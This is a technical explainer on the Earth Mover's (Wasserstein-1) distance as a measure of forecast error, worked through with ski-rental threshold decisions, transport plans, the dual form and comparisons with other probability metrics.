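# The Earth Mover's (Wasserstein-1) distance as a measure of forecast error for threshold decisions

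## Forecasts that give a whole distribution, and decisions made by a threshold

The Earth Mover's distance, also called the Wasserstein-1 distance, measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Forecasters can use it to measure a forecast's error, which is the distance between the forecast distribution and the true distribution of the outcome. How much money an error of a given size can cost depends on the decision made with the forecast. Many ordinary decisions come down to picking one number, such as how many days to rent before buying, how many units to stock or what price to ask, and for these it is possible to calculate the cost quite exactly.

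Most everyday forecasts are point forecasts, which give a single value, such as 12 degrees tomorrow or 40 customers on Saturday. A distributional forecast assigns a probability to every value the outcome could take, such as a 5% chance of 30 customers, a 7% chance of 31, and so on. Besher, Pathak and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Point Forecasts*, a survey of forecasting methods, that a point forecast, an interval or a quantile (the value that the outcome stays below with some chosen probability) can all be derived from the full distribution. The distribution cannot be recovered from its average. The survey's examples of people who need the full distribution include health authorities planning hospital capacity, grid operators balancing supply against demand, and financial risk managers, who care much more about extreme losses than about the expected loss.

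One easy way to make such a forecast starts from an ordinary point forecast. The forecaster collects the method's past errors, picks one at random, adds it to today's point forecast, and repeats this a few thousand times. The results form a distributional forecast. Its accuracy depends on future errors looking like past ones, and according to the survey, the simple version of this procedure can mislead when errors on successive days are related. Because the forecast can differ from the true distribution, we write p for the true distribution and p̂ ("p-hat") for the forecast, with p(t) for the true probability that the outcome is exactly t.

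A distribution can be written as a list of probabilities or as a distribution function F, where F(x) is the probability that the outcome is at most x. F starts at 0, steps up at each possible value by the probability of that value, and ends at 1. The forecast's distribution function is F̂. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) makes F the quantity to estimate, instead of the mean or any other summary. This suits decision makers, who often need the probability that something will last longer than x days, which is 1 − F(x).

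### Renting or buying

The standard example of a decision under this kind of uncertainty is the ski rental problem. A skier will ski for an unknown number of days T and can either rent skis for 1 a day or buy them once for b, where b > 1. If the skier knew T, they would rent throughout when T < b, buy on the first morning when T > b, and do either when T = b.

Skis are only the traditional example of this problem. *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024) lists parking permits, cloud server rental and a computer caching problem among the applications. It also describes a small firm that must choose between buying machines at a high set-up cost and renting them from a cloud provider as demand comes in.

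Although the skier decides each morning whether to rent or buy, one number describes any plan without randomness. Buying ends the decisions, and until then the skier learns only that the season has not ended, so the plan must be "rent for K days, then buy if there is still skiing to do". *Beyond IID* (Besbes, Ma and Mouchtaki, 2022), a study of decisions from imperfect data, extends this to randomized plans, which amount to drawing K at random. A decision rule that is fixed completely by one number is a threshold rule. The same study also covers threshold rules for a firm that must decide how much to stock before it knows demand, and for a seller who sets a price and sells to any customer whose valuation reaches it.

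Under the rule "rent K days, then buy", the skier pays T if T is at most K, and K + b otherwise. Setting K = 0 means buying at once, and K = ∞ means never buying. The cost jumps by b after day K, so a season of K days costs K and a season one day longer costs K + b.

Since T is uncertain, the skier compares rules by their expected cost, the average of what the rule would cost over all possible seasons, each weighted by its probability. Cui and Dinitz (2026), in *Ski Rental with Distributional Predictions of Unknown Quality*, write it as a sum over the seasons that end in time and the seasons that do not:

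c(K) = [1·p(1) + 2·p(2) + … + K·p(K)] + (K + b)·(1 − F(K))

They also rearrange it into a form that is easier to reason with. The skier pays rent for day 1 for certain, for day 2 only if the season outlasts one day, for day 3 only if it outlasts two, and pays b only if it outlasts K. Hence

c(K) = [(1 − F(0)) + (1 − F(1)) + … + (1 − F(K − 1))] + b·(1 − F(K))

The skier's decision depends on the forecast only through its distribution function. Putting off the purchase by one more day changes the cost by c(K + 1) − c(K) = (1 − F(K)) − b·p(K + 1). This is negative, so waiting lowers the cost, when the chance that the season ends on that day, given that it has lasted so far, is greater than 1/b.

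### What a single number leaves out

Kim and Fan (2026), in *Robust and Consistent Ski Rental with Distributional Advice*, give a small example in which the whole distribution is useful. Skis cost b = 3. The season lasts one day with probability 0.8 and five days with probability 0.2. They number the rules by the day of purchase, which is K + 1. The costs are as follows.

| Days of renting before buying (K) | Cost if the season lasts 1 day | Cost if it lasts 5 days | Expected cost |
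|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (buy at once) | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 1 | 7 | 2.2 |
| 5 or more (never buy) | 1 | 5 | 1.8 |

Renting for one day and then buying is the best rule, at 1.6. One day's rent is cheap, and if there is a second day of skiing, the skier knows that four days remain. Renting for four days costs more than buying the skis.

The expected cost falls, rises and falls again as K grows, so the test for waiting one more day cannot find the best rule alone. Under this test, a skier who had already rented for one day would correctly buy, but a skier at K = 4 would keep renting, even though that skier should have bought earlier. Finding the best rule requires comparing all the values of K, and Kim and Fan's procedure finds the cheapest in a single pass over the possible season lengths.

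For a skier with only a point forecast, Kumar and colleagues start from the obvious rule: buy on the first day if the forecast is at least b, and otherwise rent all season. No other advice makes sense if the forecast is treated as certain, because a skier who knew T would never rent for a while and then buy. In Kim and Fan's example, the average season is 1.8 days and the most likely season is one day. Both are below b = 3, so both lead to renting throughout, which costs 1.8 on average. A forecast of five days leads to buying at once, which costs 3.0. No point forecast leads to the rule that costs 1.6.

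A cautious skier can hedge by buying a little later or earlier than the forecast suggests, and Kumar and colleagues build rules that do this. But the size of the hedge then depends on a setting for how much the skier trusts the forecaster, not on the shape of the uncertainty, which the forecast leaves out.

An extra 0.2 is a small loss, but the loss grows quickly with the stakes. Cui and Dinitz give an example of a forecast where it is large, with one peak at 2 days and another at 2b. Suppose b is 100 and each peak has half the probability. Renting for two days and then buying costs 2 half the time and 102 the other half, or 52 on average. Buying at once costs 100, and never buying costs 101 on average. The average season is 101 days, so a skier who knows only the average buys at once and pays nearly double the 52.

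Point forecasts can still be useful. Kumar and colleagues prove that their simple rule never costs more than the cheapest choice in hindsight plus the number of days by which the forecast missed. This guarantee is strong when the outcome reliably lands near the forecast, but in the two-peaked case a forecast of the average, 101 days, misses by 99 days every season.

### The plug-in rule and its regret

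The obvious way for a skier to use a distributional forecast p̂ is to treat it as exactly true, compute the expected cost of every K under it, and choose the K with the lowest. This is called the plug-in rule. Outside rent-or-buy problems, *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026), which is about when to disclose information, uses the same name for the policy that is optimal according to its own estimate. Besbes and colleagues study the same idea under the name sample average approximation, with the record of past outcomes as p̂.

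Regret measures how much a wrong forecast costs the skier. It is the expected cost of the rule used minus the expected cost of the best rule chosen with knowledge of p, both calculated with the true probabilities. Regret is never negative, and the plug-in rule has zero regret when the forecast is exact. In the example with b = 3, the skier who never buys has a regret of 0.2, and the one who buys at once has a regret of 1.4.

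A forecast can be badly wrong without causing regret, and a slightly larger error can then cause a lot. Suppose the forecaster has the two season lengths right, one day and five, but gives the short season a probability of 0.4 when the truth is 0.8. Renting for one day and then buying has a forecast cost of 2.8, which still beats buying at once for 3, so the skier follows the right rule and has no regret. If the forecast probability is 0.3 instead, the same rule has a forecast cost of 3.1, so the skier buys at once and the regret is 1.4. The decision changes at a forecast probability of one third.

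### Why the benchmark is not hindsight

Regret as defined here compares the skier with someone who knows the probabilities. Kim and Fan, and Kumar and colleagues, use a more demanding comparison, with someone who knows T itself and pays the smaller of T and b, the hindsight cost. This comparison has the advantage of needing no true distribution, so a guarantee against it can cover every possible season, including one that follows a forecast from a careless or malicious source. In the classic result of this type, a skier with no forecast who rents for b − 1 days and buys on day b never pays more than twice the hindsight cost.

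Hindsight is a poor benchmark for a forecast, however, because even a perfect forecast can fall short of it. Cui and Dinitz show this with a season that is equally likely to last b/2 or 2b days. Buying at once costs b. Renting for b/2 days and then buying costs b/2 in the short season and 3b/2 in the long one, for an average of b. No other rule does better. A skier who knew the season's length in advance would pay b/2 for the short one and b for the long one, an average of 3b/4. A skier who knows only p, even exactly, therefore pays b/4 more on average, and this gap grows in proportion to the price of the skis.

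It would be unfair to blame the forecaster for that b/4, because it comes from chance in the season and no improvement to p̂ can remove it. This is why Cui and Dinitz use the best rule for p as their benchmark. Besbes and colleagues likewise measure regret against an oracle that knows the future distribution but not the future outcome. The gap between any rule and hindsight has two parts, one from using a worse rule than the best one and one from not knowing T in advance. In the example with b = 3, the average cost is 1.4 with hindsight, 1.6 with the best rule and 1.8 for a skier who never buys. Of that skier's 0.4 gap, 0.2 comes from the worse rule and 0.2 is what learning T in advance would be worth.

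Economists call this second part the expected value of perfect information. Some work in machine learning uses "regret" for the gap to hindsight, as *Regret Equals Integrated Covariance* (2026) records, so two studies can both be correct and still report very different regrets for the same rule and season. The two benchmarks agree if the season has only one possible length.

With the benchmark fixed, we still need a measure of the error in p̂ that predicts regret. Suppose one forecast makes every season a day too long, while another is exactly right about 99% of the probability and puts the last 1% a hundred days too far out. The Earth Mover's distance multiplies the misplaced probability by how far it is out of place, so it scores both errors as one day. Counting only the misplaced probability could make the first forecast look entirely wrong and the second almost perfect. The skier's regret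 may match one of these measures or neither, and the answer may differ for a shopkeeper ordering stock.

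## Defining and calculating the Earth Mover's distance

Rubner, Tomasi and Guibas (2000), in *The Earth Mover's Distance as a Metric for Image Retrieval*, treat one distribution as earth spread over a space and the other as holes in the same space. The Earth Mover's distance is the least work needed to fill the holes, where moving one unit of earth by one unit of distance takes one unit of work. For a forecast, the earth is the probability that p̂ gives to each outcome, and the holes are the probabilities in p.

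### Transport plans

A transport plan is a table with a row for every value in the forecast and a column for every value in the truth. The entry π(x, y) is the amount of probability that moves from x to y. No entry can be negative, and the entries must satisfy two marginal constraints (the name refers to the totals in the margins of the table):

- Each row x adds up to p̂(x), so all the forecast probability on x goes somewhere.
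- Each column y adds up to p(y), so every true value receives exactly its own probability.

The work a plan requires is the sum of π(x, y)·|x − y| over all the cells. Probability that is already in the right place is entered at x = y and adds nothing to the sum. The Earth Mover's distance W1(p̂, p) is the least work required by any plan that satisfies both constraints. Cui and Dinitz measure forecast error this way in the rent-or-buy problem, and we write η for the distance between the forecast and the truth. Statisticians call a transport plan a coupling because the table is also a joint distribution of two season lengths, one drawn from the forecast and one from the truth.

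Suppose a forecast puts probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on seasons of 2, 6 and 10 days. In truth the same three probabilities belong to seasons of 3, 6 and 12 days. Here is one plan that satisfies the constraints:

| | To day 3 | To day 6 | To day 12 | Forecast total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From day 2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| From day 6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| From day 10 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| True total | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 |

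Its cost is 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.2 × 7 = 3.7. This is wasteful because the plan moves 0.2 of the probability from day 2 to day 12 and another 0.2 from day 10 back to day 3. The best plan moves all 0.5 from day 2 to day 3, leaves the 0.3 on day 6 in place, and moves the 0.2 from day 10 to day 12. Its cost is 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.9, so η is 0.9 days.

At least one plan always exists, because π(x, y) = p̂(x)·p(y) satisfies both constraints. In the example, this product plan has a cost of 3.68. The highest-cost plan, which matches the shortest forecast seasons with the longest true ones, has a cost of 5.5. A measure of forecast error has to use the minimum cost, because other plans can have a positive cost even when the forecast is perfect. If p̂ and p are the same distribution, the product plan can still move probability between days, and only the minimum-cost plan is sure to have a cost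 of zero.

The distance is the same in both directions and is zero only when the distributions are identical. It also obeys the triangle inequality, which means that going from one distribution to another by way of a third is never shorter than going directly. So if two forecast distributions for the same season are 3 days apart, at least one of them has an error of 1.5 days or more, whatever the truth is.

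Finding the optimal plan is a linear programme, meaning that the quantity to be minimised and the constraints are all sums of the unknowns multiplied by fixed numbers. Standard software can solve it, but the table grows quickly. Two distributions over a 365-day year need 133,225 entries. When the outcome is a number, such as days, units sold or a price, there is a much shorter calculation.

### The area between the two distribution functions

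On a line, the distance equals two other quantities that need no search over plans:

W1(p̂, p) = ∫ |F̂(t) − F(t)| dt = ∫₀¹ |Q̂(u) − Q(u)| du

The first integral is the area between the two distribution functions. In the second, Q(u) is the quantile at level u, the smallest value x at which F(x) reaches u, and Q̂(u) is the forecast's quantile at that level. The second integral is the average gap between quantiles at the same level.

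*A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (Wu, 2026) gives the following proof, retold here in terms of traffic. The traffic at a point t on the line is the total probability that a plan moves past t, in either direction. Probability that moves from x to y passes every point between them, a stretch of length |x − y|. The average distance that a plan moves probability is therefore the integral of the traffic over all t.

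In any transport plan, the probability that starts at or to the left of t is F̂(t), and the probability that ends there is F(t). Only probability that crosses t can account for the difference, so at least |F̂(t) − F(t)| must cross t. Integrating over all t shows that the total work of any plan, which is probability multiplied by distance moved, is at least the area between F̂ and F.

One plan that achieves this lower bound ranks both the forecast probability and the true probability from the shortest season to the longest, then moves the probability at each rank u in the forecast to the place of the same rank in the truth, from Q̂(u) to Q(u). The probability at rank u starts at or to the left of t when u is at most F̂(t), and ends there when u is at most F(t). So the ranks that cross t are those between F̂(t) and F(t), and the probability that crosses t is |F̂(t) − F(t)|, the least possible.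 Because this holds at every t, the average distance moved equals the area between F̂ and F, and no plan can have a smaller average. This distance is also the average of |Q̂(u) − Q(u)| over u, which gives the second formula.

In the example, F̂ exceeds F by 0.5 between day 2 and day 3 and by 0.2 between day 10 and day 12, and the two are equal elsewhere. The area between them is 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.9. The average gap between the quantiles is also 0.9, because the forecast is 1 day too low for the lowest 0.5 of the ranks, exact for the next 0.3 and 2 days too low for the top 0.2.

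Counting the traffic also shows where the wasteful plan loses its money:

| Stretch | Length in days | Traffic under the wasteful plan | Least possible traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 2 to day 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Day 3 to day 10 | 7 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Day 10 to day 12 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The entire excess of 2.8 comes from the middle stretch, where 0.2 moves right and 0.2 moves left. A plan on a line has the smallest possible total of probability times distance exactly when no point has probability moving through it in both directions. Several plans can meet this condition. If the forecast is split evenly between days 2 and 3 and the truth between days 3 and 4, one plan moves all the probability by one day, and another leaves the probability on day 3 in place and moves the rest by two days. Both plans have a total of 1.

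De Angelis and Gray (2021), in *Why the 1-Wasserstein distance is the area between the two marginal CDFs* (cumulative distribution functions), prove the same result another way. They start from S. S. Vallender's 1974 formula for the cost of any plan. In the terms used here, the traffic past t is F̂(t) + F(t) − 2H(t), where H(t) is the amount of probability that both starts and ends at or to the left of t. At day 5, for example, the wasteful plan has H = 0.3, so its traffic is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.4, as in the table. The choice of plan affects only H. Since H(t) cannot exceed the smaller of F̂(t) and F(t), the traffic cannot fall below the difference between them.

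Both formulas also work for continuous outcomes. *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores* (2023), a paper on detecting bias in scoring systems, compares a flat distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 with one whose density ripples around it, 1 + sin(2πkx). The area between the distribution functions is 1/(2πk), or about 0.016 for ten ripples. The distance is small because each surplus of probability is right next to a shortfall and only has to move a short way, even though the densities differ by up to 100% at some points.

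### Calculating it in one pass

To calculate the Earth Mover's distance from the area formula, list every value that has positive probability in either distribution, in increasing order. Start with a running gap and a total that are both zero. At each value, add the forecast probability to the gap and subtract the true probability. Then multiply the size of the gap, ignoring its sign, by the distance to the next value on the list, and add the result to the total.

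| Value | Forecast probability | True probability | Running gap | Days to next value | Added to total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | – | – |

The total is 0.9. The running gap is like the earth on a cart that rolls from left to right. A negative gap means the cart has left holes behind it. Earth from further on must fill them, and moving it back adds as much to the total per day as carrying it forward. The gap must return to zero at the end. If it does not, one of the two lists of probabilities does not add up to 1, a common mistake that is easy to catch here.

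Once the data are sorted, the work grows in proportion to the number of values, so the 365-day forecast takes 365 steps. Rubner and colleagues describe the same calculation under an older name, the match distance, as a sum of gaps between cumulative histograms. A second procedure produces the plan. It repeatedly takes the smallest forecast value and the smallest true value that still have probability left, matches as much probability as both have, and moves to the next value on whichever side has run out. For two equally long lists of recorded outcomes, this amounts to sorting both lists and averaging the gaps between entries of equal rank. The plan shows where in the range the error lies. In the example, the short seasons account for 0.5 of the 0.9 and the long ones for 0.4.

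### The dual form

The distance also has a description in terms of expected values, and this is the one that connects it to the cost of decisions. A function f has Lipschitz constant 1 if it changes by at most 1 for each unit of change in its input, so that |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ |x − y| for all x and y. Write E_p(f) for the average of f when the outcome follows p. Then

W1(p̂, p) = the largest value of E_p(f) − E_p̂(f) over all functions f with Lipschitz constant 1

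This is the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem. The minimum over plans is the primal form of the distance, and the maximum over functions is the dual form. *A Wasserstein distance approach for concentration of empirical risk estimates* (2019) lists the dual form as one of several equivalent definitions for distributions on the real line.

It is easy to prove that no such f can give more than the distance. Take any transport plan π. By the marginal constraints, E_p̂(f) is the sum of π(x, y)·f(x) over all the cells, and E_p(f) is the sum of π(x, y)·f(y). Hence

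E_p(f) − E_p̂(f) = sum of π(x, y)·[f(y) − f(x)] ≤ sum of π(x, y)·|x − y|

and the right-hand side is the cost of the plan. Because this is true for every plan, it is true for the cheapest one. The result makes sense if f is the price of earth at each place. When prices in two places never differ by more than the cost of carriage between them, the earth cannot gain more in value from a move than the move costs.

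The other half of the theorem, that some f attains the distance, is harder to prove in general, but on a line we can write f down. When we move probability from p̂ to p, the net amount that passes t from left to right is F̂(t) − F(t), and it gains value at the rate of f's slope there. So E_p(f) − E_p̂(f) is the integral of f's slope times F̂(t) − F(t). If f has slope +1 wherever F̂ is above F and −1 wherever it is below, the integral equals the area between F̂ and F, which is the distance.

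We can therefore check an answer without trusting the software that produced it. Any plan gives an upper limit on the distance and any allowed f gives a lower limit, so if the two are equal, both the plan and f are optimal. In the example, the plan gives 0.9 and the function f(x) = x gives 5.7 − 4.8 = 0.9, so the distance is 0.9. Vershik's history of the subject, *Kantorovich metric*, states the general test: a plan is optimal if and only if some function f with Lipschitz constant 1 changes by the full distance between every pair of places that the plan connects.

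For a decision maker, f gives the cost of a fixed rule for each outcome. If this cost changes by at most L per unit of outcome, the forecast's expected cost for the rule is within L·η of the true one. Renting all season costs T, which has Lipschitz constant 1, so a skier whose forecast is off by 0.9 days misjudges that cost by at most 0.9. The hindsight cost, the smaller of T and b, also has constant 1. But the cost of renting for two days and then buying jumps by b after the second day, so its constant is at least b. With b = 100, the skier in the example would expect this rule to cost 52, since half of the forecast seasons last only two days. Every season actually lasts at least three days, so the rule costs 102, and a forecast error of 0.9 days produces a cost error of 50.

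### The gap between the means

The function f(x) = x has constant 1, and so does f(x) = −x. Putting both into the dual form shows that

|mean of p̂ − mean of p| ≤ W1(p̂, p)

A forecaster who learns only that the true average was three days longer than the forecast average knows that η is at least 3. Rubner and colleagues used a similar bound to speed up searches by colour in a database of 20,000 photographs. They could skip any photograph whose average colour was too far from the query's, without risk of missing a good match.

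The bound is tight exactly when F̂ − F never changes sign, because the gap between the means is the area between the distribution functions with parts of opposite sign cancelling, while W1 is the same area without any cancelling. The condition means that every quantile of one distribution is at least as large as its counterpart in the other, which economists call stochastic dominance. De Angelis and Gray prove that the gap and the distance are equal in this case. In our example, the true quantile is never below the forecast one, so the gap in means equals the distance, and both are 0.9.

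The choice of plan makes no difference if the two ranges do not overlap. If the forecast allows only seasons of 1 to 5 days and the true season always lasts 8 to 12, all the probability has to move right, and every plan moves it an average distance equal to the difference between the means.

At the other extreme, two distributions can have the same mean and still be far apart. The season from the previous section lasts 2 or 200 days with equal probability, so a forecast that puts all its probability on 101 days has the correct mean. Its distance from the true distribution is 99 days, because all the probability has to move 99 days in one direction or the other. The function that reveals the error is |x − 101|, which averages 0 under the forecast and 99 under the truth.

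Shifting a biased forecast until its mean is right, the obvious repair, can still leave error in it. If we add 0.9 days to every value in the 0.9 example, the forecast seasons become 2.9, 6.9 and 10.9 days. The means now agree at 5.7, but the distance is 0.54, because the shift adds error to the part of the forecast that was already correct and still leaves the long seasons too short. The gap between the means, which equalled the distance before the shift, is now zero and no longer reflects the remaining error. A shift of one whole day gives a slightly smaller distance, 0.50, even though it overshoots the mean.

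### Units, and the need for a finite mean

The distance is in the units of the outcome. An error of 0.9 days is the same as an error of 21.6 hours, but it can't be compared directly with an error of 40 customers. The fairness paper points out that the distance changes under rescaling and under any other change of scale that preserves order. If a forecaster measures the seasons by their logarithms, so that equal ratios count as equal distances, the short seasons (2 days against 3) account for about 85% of the error in the example instead of 56%, and the long ones (10 against 12) account for the rest. Neither scale is wrong, but days are the natural choice for a skier who pays rent by the day, because η is then also an amount of rent.

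The definition also requires both distributions to have a finite mean or, if outcomes can be negative, a finite mean absolute value. Otherwise the distance may be infinite. Suppose a season lasts 2 days with probability 1/2, 4 days with probability 1/4, 8 days with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possible length contributes 1 day to the mean, so the mean is infinite, and by the bound above every forecast with a finite mean is infinitely far away. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) and *Tropical Optimal Transport and Wasserstein Distances* (2019) note that W1 is therefore not, strictly speaking, a metric on all distributions.

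An outcome with an upper limit always has a finite mean, and Cui and Dinitz assume that a season lasts at most N days. Forecasts of losses, claims or waiting times often have no such limit, so the tail is worth checking for a finite mean before reporting a distance.

### Monge, Kantorovich and the names

The French mathematician Gaspard Monge posed the transport problem in 1781 for moving soil from excavations to embankments. In Monge's version, as Wu explains, all the earth at one point must go to a single destination. This rule is too strict for forecasts. If a forecast puts all its probability on 101 days and the true distribution is split between 2 and 200 days, no plan can satisfy it. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich removed the restriction by letting earth from one point go to several destinations.

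Vershik dates this general problem to a 1942 note by Kantorovich, which also contains the dual problem and the test for an optimal plan. Kantorovich connected the problem to Monge only in a later note, and then introduced the Lipschitz functions in a joint paper with his pupil G. Sh. Rubinshtein. Accounts differ on how the problem relates to linear programming, for which Kantorovich shared the 1975 Nobel prize in economics. *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (2018) says the 1942 work helped lead to linear programming, whereas Vershik says Kantorovich already had the general planning model in the late 1930s and came to transport soon afterwards.

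Wasserstein is a German spelling of the surname of Leonid Vaserstein, who used the distance in a 1969 paper on random processes. De Angelis and Gray reprint a note in which the mathematician Cédric Villani says that Roland Dobrushin apparently introduced the term and that an explicit definition is hard to find in Vaserstein's own work. In *L.V.Kantorovich and Linear Programming* (2007), Vershik calls the attribution to Vaserstein plainly incorrect. Corrado Gini and Giorgio Dall'Aglio also have a claim, since they found formulas for the distance on the real line. Wu quotes Ludger Rüschendorf's half-serious suggestion of joining the names of five of the discoverers with hyphens.

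The "1" in Wasserstein-1 is the power to which each distance is raised in the cost. Wasserstein-2 squares each distance, averages the squares and takes the square root, so it penalises long moves more heavily and is never smaller than W1.

The name "earth mover's distance" comes from computer vision. In 1989, Shmuel Peleg, Michael Werman and Hillel Rom compared grey-scale images by treating each pixel as a heap of pebbles and matching the pebbles in one image to those in the other so that the total distance between matched pebbles was as small as possible. Jorge Stolfi suggested the name in 1994, and *A Metric for Distributions with Applications to Image Databases* (Rubner, Tomasi and Guibas, 1998) introduced it in print.

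### Outcomes that do not lie on a line

Kantorovich's problem also applies to outcomes that are not numbers, as long as there is a ground distance, a rule for how far apart any two outcomes are. The definition, the marginal constraints and the dual form stay the same. The area and quantile formulas do not extend to two or more dimensions, because they depend on which outcomes lie to the left of t, and there is no such order in those dimensions. Vershik writes that there are apparently no explicit formulas for these cases.

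Some one-dimensional outcomes, such as times of day, lie on a circle rather than a line. If the forecast is 11 p.m. and the event happens at 1 a.m., the error is two hours, but the one-pass procedure, applied to the numbers 23 and 1, gives 22 hours.

In such cases one has to solve the linear programme. For two distributions with n values each, Rubner and colleagues give a running time that grows as n³ log n, so doubling n makes the computation take more than eight times as long. They kept n small by grouping similar colours, with an average of about nine groups per photograph. They also prove a version of the bound on the means, in which the distance between the two centres of mass replaces the gap between the means. This version holds if the ground distance comes from a norm, as ordinary straight-line distance does.

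Choosing the ground distance is often the harder part. Someone who forecasts temperature and rainfall together has to decide how many millimetres of error in rainfall are as bad as one degree of error in temperature. For sequences of events, one option is the share of positions at which two sequences differ, which Vershik identifies as the ground distance behind a theorem by Donald Ornstein on random processes. In some experiments, Rubner and colleagues used a ground distance that levels off, so that a few very different colours could not dominate the result. If any two different outcomes count as 1 apart, however similar they are, the Earth Mover's distance is the amount of probability that has to move, which equals the total variation distance.

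## Choosing a distance: what each one counts as a large error

The total variation distance counts misplaced probability equally whether it is off by one day or fifty, while the Earth Mover's distance weights it by the number of days. Forecasters also use the Kolmogorov distance, the Cramér distance and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and a forecast that scores well on one measure can score very badly on another.

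Suppose the season lasts exactly 10 days, with certainty. Forecast A puts all its probability on day 11, and forecast B puts all of it on day 60. Forecast C puts 99% on day 10, where it belongs, and 1% on day 1,010. The measures are:

- Total variation distance: half the sum of |p(x) − p̂(x)| over all outcomes x. It is also the largest error in the probability of any event whatsoever.
- Kullback–Leibler divergence: the sum of p(x)·ln(p(x)/p̂(x)) over the outcomes x that can really occur.
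- Kolmogorov distance: the largest value of |F(t) − F̂(t)| at any single point t.
- Cramér distance: ∫ (F(t) − F̂(t))² dt.
- Earth Mover's distance: ∫ |F(t) − F̂(t)| dt.

| | A: day 11 | B: day 60 | C: 1% on day 1,010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Kullback–Leibler | infinite | infinite | 0.01 |
| Kolmogorov | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Cramér | 1 | 50 | 0.1 |
| Earth Mover's | 1 | 50 | 10 |

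A and B both get the worst possible score under total variation, Kullback–Leibler and Kolmogorov, but they lead to very different decisions. If skis cost 30, a skier who trusts A rents throughout and pays 10, the least possible, while one who trusts B buys on the first morning and pays 30.

Forecast C is almost perfect on the same three measures, but its Earth Mover's distance is 10 days, because 1% of the probability is 1,000 days out of place. This seems to exaggerate the error, since a skier who trusts C plans to rent for 10 days and then buy, and that plan costs 10 in the true season. But if the forecast is 10 days for certain and the 1% chance of 1,010 days is real, the distance is still 10, and a skier who relies on the forecast and never buys pays 20 on average, against 10.3 for renting 10 days and then buying. *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) gives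 the general version. If a share 1/n of the probability lies n days away, the Earth Mover's distance is 1 for every n, while the Kolmogorov distance is 1/n, which approaches zero as n grows.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite for A and B because both give zero probability to the season that occurs. Leaving 1% on day 10 would reduce it to ln 100, about 4.6, for either forecast, so it still would not distinguish a miss of one day from a miss of fifty. Swapping forecast and truth also changes the divergence. For C it rises from 0.01 to infinity, because the forecast then gives zero probability to a season that can happen.

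The Kullback–Leibler divergence depends on the ratio between the probabilities that two distributions give each outcome. Gibbs and Su compare a flat distribution over ten outcomes with two others. The first puts 0.6 on one outcome and 0.1 on each of four more, and the second puts 0.2 on each of the same five. Both have a total variation distance of 0.5 from the flat distribution, but the Kullback–Leibler divergence is 1.075 for the first and 0.693 for the second. If the ten outcomes are successive days and the five fall on days one to five, with the 0.6 on day one, the Earth Mover's distances are 3.5 and 2.5 days. Shuffling the days would change the Earth Mover's distances but not the other two measures. Bellemare, Danihelka and colleagues (2017) stress in *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients* that the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures only changes in probability,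 while the Earth Mover's distance also reflects how far apart the outcomes are.

Total variation is also uninformative when a forecast is built from a few thousand simulated outcomes and the true distribution is continuous. The distance is then always 1, however good the simulation, because the event "the outcome is exactly one of the simulated values" has probability 1 under the forecast and 0 under the true distribution.

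### The gap at a single threshold

For a threshold t, the difference F(t) − F̂(t) is the error in the forecast probability that the outcome falls at or below t. Someone who only needs to know whether the season will be over by day 30 cares only about the gap at day 30. For that person, forecast A is exactly right, since its only gap is at day 10, while forecast B is completely wrong, since its gap is 1 at every whole day from 10 to 59.

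The Kolmogorov distance is the gap at the worst threshold. The Earth Mover's distance adds up the gaps over all thresholds, and the Cramér distance adds up their squares. A forecast with an Earth Mover's distance of 1 day could therefore be wrong by 1 at one threshold, by 0.1 at ten thresholds, or by 0.01 at a hundred. For these three forecasts, the Kolmogorov and Cramér distances are both 1, 0.1 and 0.01, respectively. If seasons last at most N days and a skier's threshold is equally likely to be any of those N days, the average error in the probability the skier needs is the Earth Mover's distance divided by N.

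*Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning Using Sliced Divergences* (2026) describes a family of distances calculated by raising the gap at each threshold to a power, integrating over all thresholds, and taking the matching root. Power 1 gives the Earth Mover's distance, and power 2 gives the square root of the Cramér distance. As the power grows, the largest gap dominates and the distance approaches the Kolmogorov distance.

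Because it squares differences, the Cramér distance is not a metric, although its square root is, according to *Energy distance and evolution problems* (2025). For example, a forecast split evenly between days 10 and 11 is 0.25 from a forecast with all its probability on day 10 and 0.25 from one with all its probability on day 11. Those two forecasts are 1 apart, which is more than 0.25 + 0.25, so the triangle inequality fails. With square roots the distances are 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and the inequality holds.

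Calculating the Cramér distance does not require distribution functions. It equals the average difference between a random draw from the forecast and one from the truth, minus half the average difference between two draws from the forecast, minus half the average difference between two draws from the truth. For forecast C this is 10 − 9.9 − 0, or 0.1. Doubling the result gives the energy distance, which also works for outcomes in several dimensions. The Cramér distance is attractive mainly for training and scoring forecasts. Bellemare and colleagues recommend it because sampled outcomes give unbiased estimates of the direction in which to adjust a model, which is not true of the Earth Mover's distance. *CRPS-Optimal Binning for Univariate Conformal Regression* (2026) notes that the Cramér distance becomes a standard score for forecasts when a single recorded outcome replaces the truth.

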